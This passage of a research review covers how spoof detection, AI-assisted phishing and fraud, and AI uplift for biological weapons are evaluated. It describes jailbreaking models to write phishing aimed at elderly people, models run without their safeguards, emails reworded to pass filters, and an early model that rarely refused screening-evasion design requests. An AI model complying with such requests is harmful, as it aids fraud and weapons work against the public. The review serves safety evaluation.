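Howard and colleagues' results affect how to read a spoof success rate, although they did not test any spoofs. A bank whose system turned away 14% of its customers would probably loosen the threshold, and more spoofs would then get through than in the laboratory. Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the threshold before the test, then measuring both kinds of error at that setting and in realistic conditions. The FIDO Alliance partly addresses it by requiring vendors of remote face checks to keep one threshold throughout.

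### What a certificate covers

Companies often advertise their spoof detection by the level of the test it has passed. Innovatrics, for example, describes its software as compliant with "Level 1 and Level 2" of ISO 30107-3. The standard defines no such levels for products, only "levels of evaluation" for different parts of a system.

VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* explains that Levels 1 to 3 belong to the testing programme of iBeta, a laboratory. Level 1 uses cheap fakes that are easy to make, Level 2 uses more expensive ones, and Level 3 adds custom-made, highly realistic masks. Paravision agrees that iBeta sets the levels and the pass marks. Both companies sell identity products, but iBeta's own account supports them. In Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored post, iBeta's staff say they developed Level 3 themselves after clients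 asked for a harder test.

Other laboratories use different labels. The letters listed in *Attestation Letters*, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, refer to Levels A and B under the same ISO standard. A product's "Level 2" therefore means little unless the buyer knows which laboratory's scale it refers to.

The names of official bodies can also mislead. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. iBeta holds accreditation from NIST, and NIST's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) states that this accreditation demonstrates the laboratory's technical competence for a defined scope. The accreditation does not mean that NIST has tested the products iBeta approves.

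A product may also pass a spoofing test while rejecting many genuine users. According to Paravision, iBeta requires a product to stop every attack in the test but often lets it reject up to 15% of genuine users. Some vendors don't publish their actual rejection rate, so a buyer may see the perfect security result without knowing how often the product rejects genuine users.

iBeta also lets vendors retry after a failure, twice in the preparatory phase and once during the test itself, at all three levels. A product that misses 1% of spoofs and faces 150 independent attempts has a 22% chance of stopping them all the first time. If the product is unchanged, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in two tries. In practice, the vendor would probably change the product after a failure, which might make it safer in general or just better at stopping the laboratory's particular fakes.

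Finally, approval applies only to the version the laboratory tested. Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometric PAD compliance letter listing to help buyers* reports that updates are not covered, and that some clients choose not to disclose that they took part. Idiap prints the version number beside each letter and marks two letters from 2022 as superseded by a 2025 evaluation. VU Security advises buyers to ask for the laboratory, the level, the date and the product version.

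### Government tests since 2023

Tests that compare many products give buyers more information, but people can read too much into these tests too. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* took an optimistic view of the 2023 test. Ngan and colleagues wrote more cautiously that only a small percentage of the algorithms had shown notable detection capabilities. They also found that combining the scores of four good algorithms beat the best single one on every type of impersonation attack. Their test is now three years old and covered only passive detectors, which judge a picture or video without asking the person to do something such as blink or turn their head, as active detectors do.

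DHS has since tested both kinds. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes the first test, which involved six active and 15 passive systems, 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Two systems of each kind stopped every attack. The median error rate on printouts and screens was 2%, but one system missed 88% of them. Some active systems were also hard to use, and the worst of them accepted genuine users only 41% of the time.

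The four systems with perfect results could still have a true miss rate of about 0.25%, by the rule of three, if each had faced 1,200 independent attacks. One of the four was from ID R&D, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. In NIST's test, an algorithm from the same company had missed 42% of two attack types. The software may have improved, or the DHS test may not have included those attacks. Outsiders can't tell which, because NIST never disclosed what the attacks were.

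DHS ran a second test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in 2025. Biometric Update reports that three of the six active systems met the DHS limit on missed attacks, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. That system, Paravision's, missed 1.7% of attacks. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly more than DHS allowed. The attacks and limits may have changed since the first test, so the worse results don't show that products have got worse.

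Vendors can advertise the good part of a mixed result. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware highlighted its passive system's success against all "class C" attacks, although the system missed too many attacks overall to meet the limit. Facephi explains that in the earlier DHS test, class C meant sophisticated attacks that needed specialised hardware and a large investment, while classes A and B included printouts, screens and paper masks. If the classes meant the same in 2025, the attacks that Aware's passive system missed were the cheaper kinds.

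## How are AI-assisted fraud and impersonation evaluated?

A biometric test ends when a system accepts or rejects a spoof. In many frauds, the last safeguard is a person who reads an email or takes a call and decides whether to click, reply or pay. An evaluator of these frauds has to choose how far an attack must get before it counts as a success.

| What the evaluator scores | What counts as success | What can stop the attack in the test |
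|---|---|---|
| The AI model's text | A grader judges the text useful to a criminal | The model's refusal |
| A person's reaction | The person clicks a link or does what the sender asks | The person's suspicion, and sometimes a mail filter |
| The whole interaction | The person completes the harmful action | Warnings, identity checks and the person's own judgement |

### Grading the text

The UK AI Security Institute evaluates AI-assisted fraud by grading the text a model produces. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes its test, which covers romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives to trick their staff. For each crime, the researchers imagined three kinds of criminal: a person with few technical skills, a person with programming or security knowledge, and an organised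 group. Police and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic.

Many misuse tests consist of a single question. Each of the Institute's "long-form tasks" has 12 prompts, two for each of six stages from planning the crime to scaling it up. The prompts stay the same whatever the model answers. Each task has one version that states the criminal purpose openly and another that requests the same information under an innocent pretext. The researchers ran the tasks on 14 models.

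Another AI model, GPT-4.1, graded every response from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measures whether the response contains material ready for use in an attack. "Information access" measures whether it gathers information better than a web search. On both scales, 1 is a refusal and 2 is generic or easily found information. A 4 for actionability means a criminal could use the material immediately.

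For actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. For information access, the figures were 67.5% and 7.5%. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models provide little help with fraud unless the user tries hard to get around their safeguards.

A low score can mean that a model lacked the ability to help or that its safeguards limited its help, and much of the evidence points to safeguards. Asking for the same information under an innocent pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The highest predicted actionability score under the innocent pretext was 3.26, for a small Llama model retrained to remove its safety guardrails. The lowest was 1.45, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model. The test therefore measures developers' safeguards more than each model's ability to assist fraud.

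In its summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the AI Security Institute attributes the high-scoring responses almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or removed guardrails. The paper's figures make this doubtful. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored" in this way, and 22.5% of their responses scored 4 or more for actionability. But the researchers ran many of the other models at several settings, so these two produced only about one in 15 of all responses and roughly a quarter of the high actionability scores. For information access, their rate of high scores was 10.7%, not far above the 7.5% for all models.

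The test covers only text, although much of the reported AI fraud involves synthetic images and video. The researchers had experts judge what a search engine would have found, rather than comparing the models with people using one, so the results do not measure uplift directly. They also tried only simple ways around the safeguards, and the newest models they tested date from 2025.

OpenAI's published claim about fraud is also about how a model responds to requests. In the safety overview accompanying its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it receives harmful requests, such as requests to commit fraud, while working as an agent. OpenAI also reports progress on handling unsafe requests safely and on not refusing harmless ones, two goals that often conflict.

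These claims are about developer safeguards, not downstream ones. The fraud claim does not cover voice cloning or how persuasive the model's messages are, and it cannot be used to estimate how often a fraud would succeed if the model did help.

### Counting clicks

Research on how people act when targeted by AI-assisted fraud has focused on phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal information or do something harmful. Spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient.

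Some studies only ask people for their opinions. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants rated AI-written spear-phishing messages 60.2 out of 100 on average for how convincing they were, and chose "open the link" as their likely reaction in 36.9% of responses. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also relies on ratings, because testing such emails on the people they target raises ethical concerns. Survey answers have no consequences for participants, so both studies measure output realism.

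For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent real emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. They counted an email as successful if the recipient clicked its link, which led to a page of security advice.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
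| Personalised, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides those clicks by the number of emails sent, not the number delivered.

The human author was a senior phishing researcher who had the same information as the AI and spent seven minutes on each email, or about half an hour of skilled work per click. The AI emails cost about $0.03 each, or roughly 30 cents per click. A criminal with a long list of targets might therefore prefer the AI even though its emails succeed less than half as often.

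Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from the lead author's institute, gives a factor of 2.4. Both figures are probably too high, because the groups were not alike. Employees with no public information online could receive only generic emails, and they clicked less often than the others who received them. The fairer comparison is among people who did have public information, some of whom the researchers had randomly chosen to receive generic emails:

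| Public information about the recipient | AI-personalised emails clicked | Generic emails clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Much | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) |

Personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8 in this comparison, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the groups that received generic emails were small. It made little difference for people with the most information online. Czybik and colleagues found that when the AI had more material, it paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details, which may have made the emails less convincing.

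The researchers put their server on the university mail filter's list of trusted senders so that the filter would not block any of these emails. They also report that the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when exposed to the attacks, but they do not explain how they ran that check. If the figure is right, the filter would hardly have changed the click rates. They add that a filter could have caught the campaign once it identified the sender names, which many of the emails shared.

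The employees had not individually consented either, and they could not opt out of the trial, which was part of mandatory security training. The university had announced the training beforehand and told staff to delete suspicious emails, which probably reduced the number of clicks.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 101 people, recruited mainly through universities. They had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" but did not know that the researchers would track their clicks. The click rate was 12% for a control email adapted from ordinary spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that people could correct.

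The researchers sent these emails to real inboxes, where a filter could have stopped them. But they had reworded the control email until mail programs accepted it and had taken steps to keep all the emails out of spam folders, so the click rates describe emails that had been prepared to get past filters.

The tie between AI and human experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. The AI emails also used more personal detail than the experts' emails. In the German trial, where both had the same information, the human author did much better, but the AI models were small ones run on the researchers' own computers. Both trials used models that are now well behind the best available.

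The gap between 54% and 10.4% shows why a click rate shouldn't be treated as a property of an AI model. The two trials used different models, but they also had different recipients and differed in whether anyone had warned those recipients about phishing.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, studied phishing against older people, who lose a lot of money to fraud. They first checked whether six models would write phishing messages, then sent AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked. The rate per email was lower, at 4.5% of 268 emails, because most volunteers received more than one. The study sent no human-written emails for comparison, so it measures how often the attack succeeds but not the uplift from using AI.

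It also shows that a model's willingness to help doesn't guarantee that its output will succeed. DeepSeek's model complied with at least 70% of requests of at least one kind, but none of its 40 emails got a click. By the rule of three, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Heiding and Lermen call their work an end-to-end evaluation, but it ends when the target clicks. One person who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told them that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. A click rate doesn't account for such safeguards or for victims who become suspicious after clicking.

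### A week of conversation

Some frauds, such as romance-baiting scams, depend on a relationship instead of a single message. Criminals gain a victim's trust over weeks or months and then push a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners for seven days. The participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent.

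At the end, 46% of participants did what the AI asked, compared with 18% for the human operator. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI. With 22 people, that is about ten against four, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The comparison with a human operator, which the study of older people lacked, makes this a test of what AI adds.

Gressel and colleagues also ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them. The conversations looked harmless because the early stages of the scam consist of friendly talk. The researchers estimate from interviews with 145 insiders that these stages take up 87% of the labour in a scam operation. Senior staff handle the final stage, in which the victim pays. The experiment did not include this stage, so the 46% measures how often people complied with a stranger's request, not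 how often they lost money.

### Scoring the whole interaction

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, propose following an attack until the victim either completes the harmful action or avoids it. They focus on AI impersonation in calls and targeted messages, and argue that there are two gaps in the common assumption that a deepfake detector with a high test score will prevent fraud.

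The first gap is external validity, or whether a detector works as well in real use as in testing. New generators may not leave the traces that the detector was trained to find, and compression in video-call software may remove them. Several of the spoof detectors discussed earlier failed on unfamiliar data.

The second gap is consequential validity, meaning whether detecting a fake prevents the deception. Even a perfect detector can flag a fake after the victim has sent the money. The recipient may also ignore the warning or have no way to verify the caller.

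Ho and colleagues describe two attacks that were stopped without media analysis. When a criminal impersonated a Ferrari executive, the person he contacted asked a question that only the real executive could have answered. In Japan, a suspected deepfake job applicant withdrew after learning that the company required in-person attendance, and outside analysts examined the video only later. A test of whether software could classify that video correctly would not measure the protection that the attendance requirement provided.

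The proposed evaluation would score scenarios. Each scenario specifies the channel, the people's roles, the action the attacker wants, the decision point at which the recipient can complete that action, and the conditions that end the scenario. The defence may analyse the voice or video. It may also look for signs in the conversation, such as an unverified claim to authority, a departure from normal procedure or growing pressure to act. The scoring does not depend on which evidence the defence uses.

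The attack prevention rate (APR) is the share of attack scenarios in which the recipient does not complete the harmful action. A correct alarm does not count if it comes after the recipient has paid. Subtracting the APR from 100% gives the end-to-end attack success rate against the defences tested.

A defence could reach an APR of 100% by blocking every call, so Ho and colleagues pair APR with the benign pass-through rate (BPR), the share of legitimate interactions that proceed without unnecessary intervention. They want the legitimate scenarios to resemble the attacks, for example by including real executives making urgent requests. Otherwise a defence could score well just by reacting to urgency.

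Many attacks fail even without a defence because the recipient is suspicious or busy. The researchers therefore call for a control group with no defence. Suppose 90% of attacks fail with the defence and 60% fail in a comparable group without it. The defence raised the failure rate by 30 percentage points, so crediting it with all 90 would triple its apparent benefit.

Timing has its own measure, the decision margin:

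m = t<sub>decision</sub> − t<sub>intervention</sub>

If an employee could make a transfer six minutes into a call, a warning at four minutes leaves a margin of two minutes, and a warning at seven leaves a margin of minus one. A positive margin makes prevention possible, but the employee may still transfer the money.

### Why a good defence can produce mostly false alarms

Precision, the share of interventions that concern real attacks, depends heavily on how common attacks are. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with a defence that has an APR of 90% and a BPR of 99%, applied to 100,000 interactions of which one in a thousand is an attack.

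There are 100 attacks, and the defence stops 90 of them. It also intervenes in 1% of the 99,900 legitimate interactions, which is 999. The precision is therefore

90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%

or about 11 false alarms for every attack stopped. The same calculation gives very different results under other assumptions:

| Share of interactions that are attacks | BPR | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Precision |
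|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The AUC, a common measure of how well a detector separates fakes from genuine media, would be the same in the first, second and fourth rows. A buyer who saw only the AUC could not tell whether staff would face about one false alarm per attack stopped or more than a hundred.

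Low precision may still be acceptable. Eleven unnecessary callbacks are worth making to stop one large fraudulent transfer, but few people would tolerate a phone service that interrupted so many ordinary calls. Checking only high-value requests can raise precision if attacks make up a larger share of them than of requests overall.

The example assumes that every prevented attack received an intervention, but the definition of APR also counts attacks that fail by themselves. If 60 of the 90 attacks had failed before the defence acted, only 30 interventions would have been against real attacks, and the precision would be 2.9%. Testers would need to record interventions and outcomes separately, as Ho and colleagues recommend.

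Ho and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it empirically. They have not released a set of scenarios. Nor have they shown that human or AI judges would agree on the warning signs in a conversation, or that using those signs would prevent more fraud than analysing the voice and video alone. To find out, they suggest running comparable scenarios with no automated defence, with defences that use each kind of evidence separately, and with a defence that uses both.

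Such a test would face the same difficulty as the phishing trials. The researchers suggest, among other things, having trained role-players attack participants over real communication channels. Hiding these attacks among routine calls would make people's reactions more realistic but informed consent harder to obtain. Participants who know an attack is coming may be more careful than usual, so the researchers want evaluators to report what participants knew alongside every result.

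## How is AI help with biological weapons evaluated?

Evaluators can't run a biological test to its real outcome, as they can with a fraud experiment in which a role-player stays on the call until the target pays or hangs up. Somebody would have to make a weapon, which would be a serious crime, and an accident could harm people who never agreed to take part. Evaluators instead use harmless substitutes, such as a written plan or a laboratory exercise. When they call a biological test "end to end", they mean it covers the whole substitute task, not the whole route to an attack.

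Some substitutes are much further from the outcome than others. The table starts with the most distant.

| Evaluation | What the evaluator scores | Who judges | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Share of correct answers | An answer key or an AI grader | Whether anyone could use the answers |
| Review of answers or plans | How useful and feasible they look | Specialists or AI graders with a rubric | Whether the plan works, and what people could do without AI |
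| Uplift trial on written tasks | Difference between people with and without AI | Specialists or an answer key | All physical work |
| Laboratory trial | Share of people who complete harmless tasks | Staff who measure samples without knowing who had AI | Getting materials, setting up a laboratory, and everything after the laboratory work |

### Knowledge questions

Question sets are the cheapest of these tests and easiest to repeat for each new model. The UK AI Security Institute keeps two private sets, one for chemistry and one for biology, with more than 280 open-ended questions each. Experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% on the biology questions. The best models passed that score in 2024 and by 2025 had beaten it by up to 60% in relative terms, which implies a top score of about 61%.

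Models also do well on questions about experiments that have gone wrong. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties (METR, 2026). Newer models still score far above specialists. Experts average 0.221 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, according to the system card (a safety report published with a model) that Anthropic released in September 2026.

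Small differences between models at this level mean little. When Anthropic updated how it runs the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order.

These scores also don't account for the user's skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that specialists write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. A model that does well on expert questions can therefore be of little help to a beginner.

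### Judging a written plan

The UK AI Security Institute also has models write laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI graders score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. To check the scores, the Institute had some of the protocols tested in a real laboratory. Few evaluators of written plans do this, but the Institute does not report how many protocols it tested or how often high-scoring protocols worked.

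Anthropic relies more on human specialists. For Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to work through attack scenarios with the model. They used a version without its usual safeguards, so the exercise tested what the model could contribute rather than whether it would refuse. The experts rated uplift, or how much the model helped, from 0 to 4 and feasibility from 0 to 3. The median uplift rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, which would mean it offered the rare insights of a world-leading expert.

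An uplift rating of this kind is an informed opinion, because the experts did not repeat the work without the model and had to imagine how they would have managed. Several of them concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One expert cautioned that they may have this impression partly because errors are hard to spot outside one's own field, which would mean the plans look best to the people least able to check them.

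The later tests of Mythos 5.1 support that caution. Reviewers found that the model's plans were optimistic and that it readily revised them when challenged, but users who did not know how to challenge it kept its errors. The experts rated the scenarios they had produced with the model as largely feasible. When Anthropic's science fellows tried a similar exercise, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. Both groups used the same model, so the difference probably came from the users, although the experts were also grading scenarios they had helped to write.

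Ratings vary between judges too. Two chemistry experts considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a zero.

### Uplift on written tasks

A controlled trial measures uplift against a comparison group instead of relying on an expert's guess. In the UK AI Security Institute's protocol study, for example, AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so there is little doubt that AI helped with the writing.

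An odds ratio can sound larger than the change it describes. If 20% of the internet-only group had written feasible protocols, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54% of the AI group had, which is 2.7 times the percentage. If the internet-only figure had been 50%, the AI figure would be 82%, only about 1.6 times the percentage.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of computer-based work, with eight sets of tasks. Ten people without a science background took written and multiple-choice tests over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. None had much background in biology. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models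 did alone, so their submitted answers did not reflect the models' full ability.

Anthropic's main plan-writing trial used more experienced people, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric that includes 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

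| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of six biologists who had only the internet. This is evidence of uplift, but the groups were very small. Users of Opus 4.6 made more critical errors on average than users of the older Opus 4.5. However, the Opus 4.5 users had four days to use their 16 hours, instead of three, and chance alone could easily shift an average across ten people.

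This rubric is stricter than an ordinary rating because it counts critical failures, which are errors that make a protocol useless. A protocol with such an error could still earn most of the 96 points and impress a casual reader. Even the best protocol had two critical failures, so every group's success rate would be zero. The failure count shows how far each group was from a working protocol, which the success rate alone would not.

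Even if none of the 12 people succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 22%. Someone would also have to carry out even a flawless protocol, and Anthropic emphasises that a large gap would remain between protocol and execution because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

In another trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. External graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Everyone in this trial had the model, so the graders again had to rely on their own opinion of how much it helped.

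### Novices in a laboratory

The largest published trial of physical laboratory work is the 153-person study that CSIS compared with the British protocol result. Hong and colleagues ran it for Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

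Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. The virus used does not cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial, like Anthropic's, did not test developer safeguards.

The researchers had registered the primary outcome in advance: completing all three of the central tasks.

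| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | One-sided *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The first row gives the main result, which shows no benefit from AI. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people succeeded in both groups, so the trial was too small. It would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

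The cell-growing task shows the clearest sign of a benefit. Among people who attended regularly, the difference was statistically significant, and the AI group as a whole succeeded about six days sooner. This is suggestive, but the researchers compared four tasks. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one *P* value of 0.025 or lower.

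Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32. The estimate is higher because it also draws on the better results from other tasks, while only nine people succeeded at the three central tasks together. Pooling is a reasonable way to handle scarce data, but the researchers chose it after seeing how low the completion rates were.

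People with AI were also more likely to start a task and tended to get further. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This partial progress wouldn't help an attacker who had to finish within eight weeks, but it may make one with more time more likely to finish eventually.

The trial comes closer to measuring the outcome than any other published test, but it leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. But participants could not ask another person for help or study at home, as a real attacker could. Some of these differences made the trial easier than a real attempt and others made it harder, so the 5.2% cannot be turned into an estimate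 of anyone's chance of making a weapon.

### Why did good answers not produce good laboratory work?

Models that beat most virologists on written questions did not clearly improve laboratory performance. One explanation is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice or by watching others. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique instead of just describing it.

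Tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than people assume, though. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it requires tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Jia, Bostock and Mak warn against treating inexperience as a security measure in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), because they believe basic laboratory skills could be enough for some kinds of misuse.

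The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, concentrating on how they chose materials for one of the central tasks, a stage that takes no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials chose the right ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

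But many people had requested several options, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. The other 29 used an approach that could have worked. The 12 successes are 21% of the original 56 but 41% of these 29.

Better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone else up to 41%, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis still changes the interpretation of the trial, because about half of the people who requested materials went wrong at a stage that could be done entirely on a computer. A written test could in principle have caught that failure if it had used the questions novices ask instead of ones written by specialists.

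The evidence is mixed on whether using AI more would have helped. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model succeeded more often. The Institute gives no figures, and the result may arise because keen participants both ask more questions and practise more.

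### Have newer models changed the answer?

Newer models would probably help novices more, but nobody has published the experiment that would settle this. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes that misled participants in an earlier trial, and cope better with poorly written questions. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. However, their evidence is about the accuracy of the models' advice, and they did not test a new group of novices in a laboratory.

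Developers' recent tests also consist of written or simulated work. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a defensive task as its harmless substitute. Teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The two of the five teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. With so few teams and no group working without AI, the result is little more than an early sign that AI can substitute for expertise in written work.

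In a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, two measures of the same reports gave very different results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that graders estimated the reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model. Participants had 16 hours, or about two working days, so the estimate implies that the work went more than seven times as fast. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning if a later model overcame the remaining weaknesses.

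OpenAI has tried a substitute in which no person does the laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms without further instructions. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes. The simulated facility was advanced and well funded, so the result would apply to a very different attacker from Active Site's novices. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would cause concern.

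Independent testers have not seen a sudden jump in capability. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this earlier model beat everything the group had previously tested on three of its four sets of knowledge questions. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for previous models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

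The Active Site result is therefore a poor guide to current models, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The method is still useful. Repeating the study with 2026 models, more participants and easier intermediate goals would be much more informative than another high score on a question set.

Even a clear laboratory result would have to be converted into an estimate of risk. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. They evidently expect other obstacles to offset much of the effect. Their forecast is a judgement, since nobody can observe enough outbreaks to check it.

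### Testing the safeguard instead

Evaluators can sometimes test a downstream safeguard without making or handling a weapon. For example, companies that make DNA to order use software to screen requests for dangerous sequences. A 2025 study in *Science* tested this software and found a gap, which the software's developers then patched. The researchers restricted access to the details to avoid helping attackers.

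AI evaluators also have an automated test of whether a model can produce designs that such screening would miss. Passing this test does not show that an attack would succeed, because a design that gets through screening is harmless if it does not work biologically. Anthropic plans to stop reporting the test because the automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not.

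SecureBio used a test of this kind to examine refusals. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused the requests throughout. These results concern developer safeguards and do not show whether any design would have got past a DNA company's checks.

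Findings about AI help with biological weapons are harder to verify than the results of a bank test because of secrecy. OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra would reveal sensitive ideas about biological threats in response to simple, open-ended prompts. Turner quotes their overall verdict that the model "shows weakness" at coming up with creative or novel threats. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas, so outsiders can't check the evidence behind the verdict.

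## How is the ability to carry out cyberattacks evaluated?

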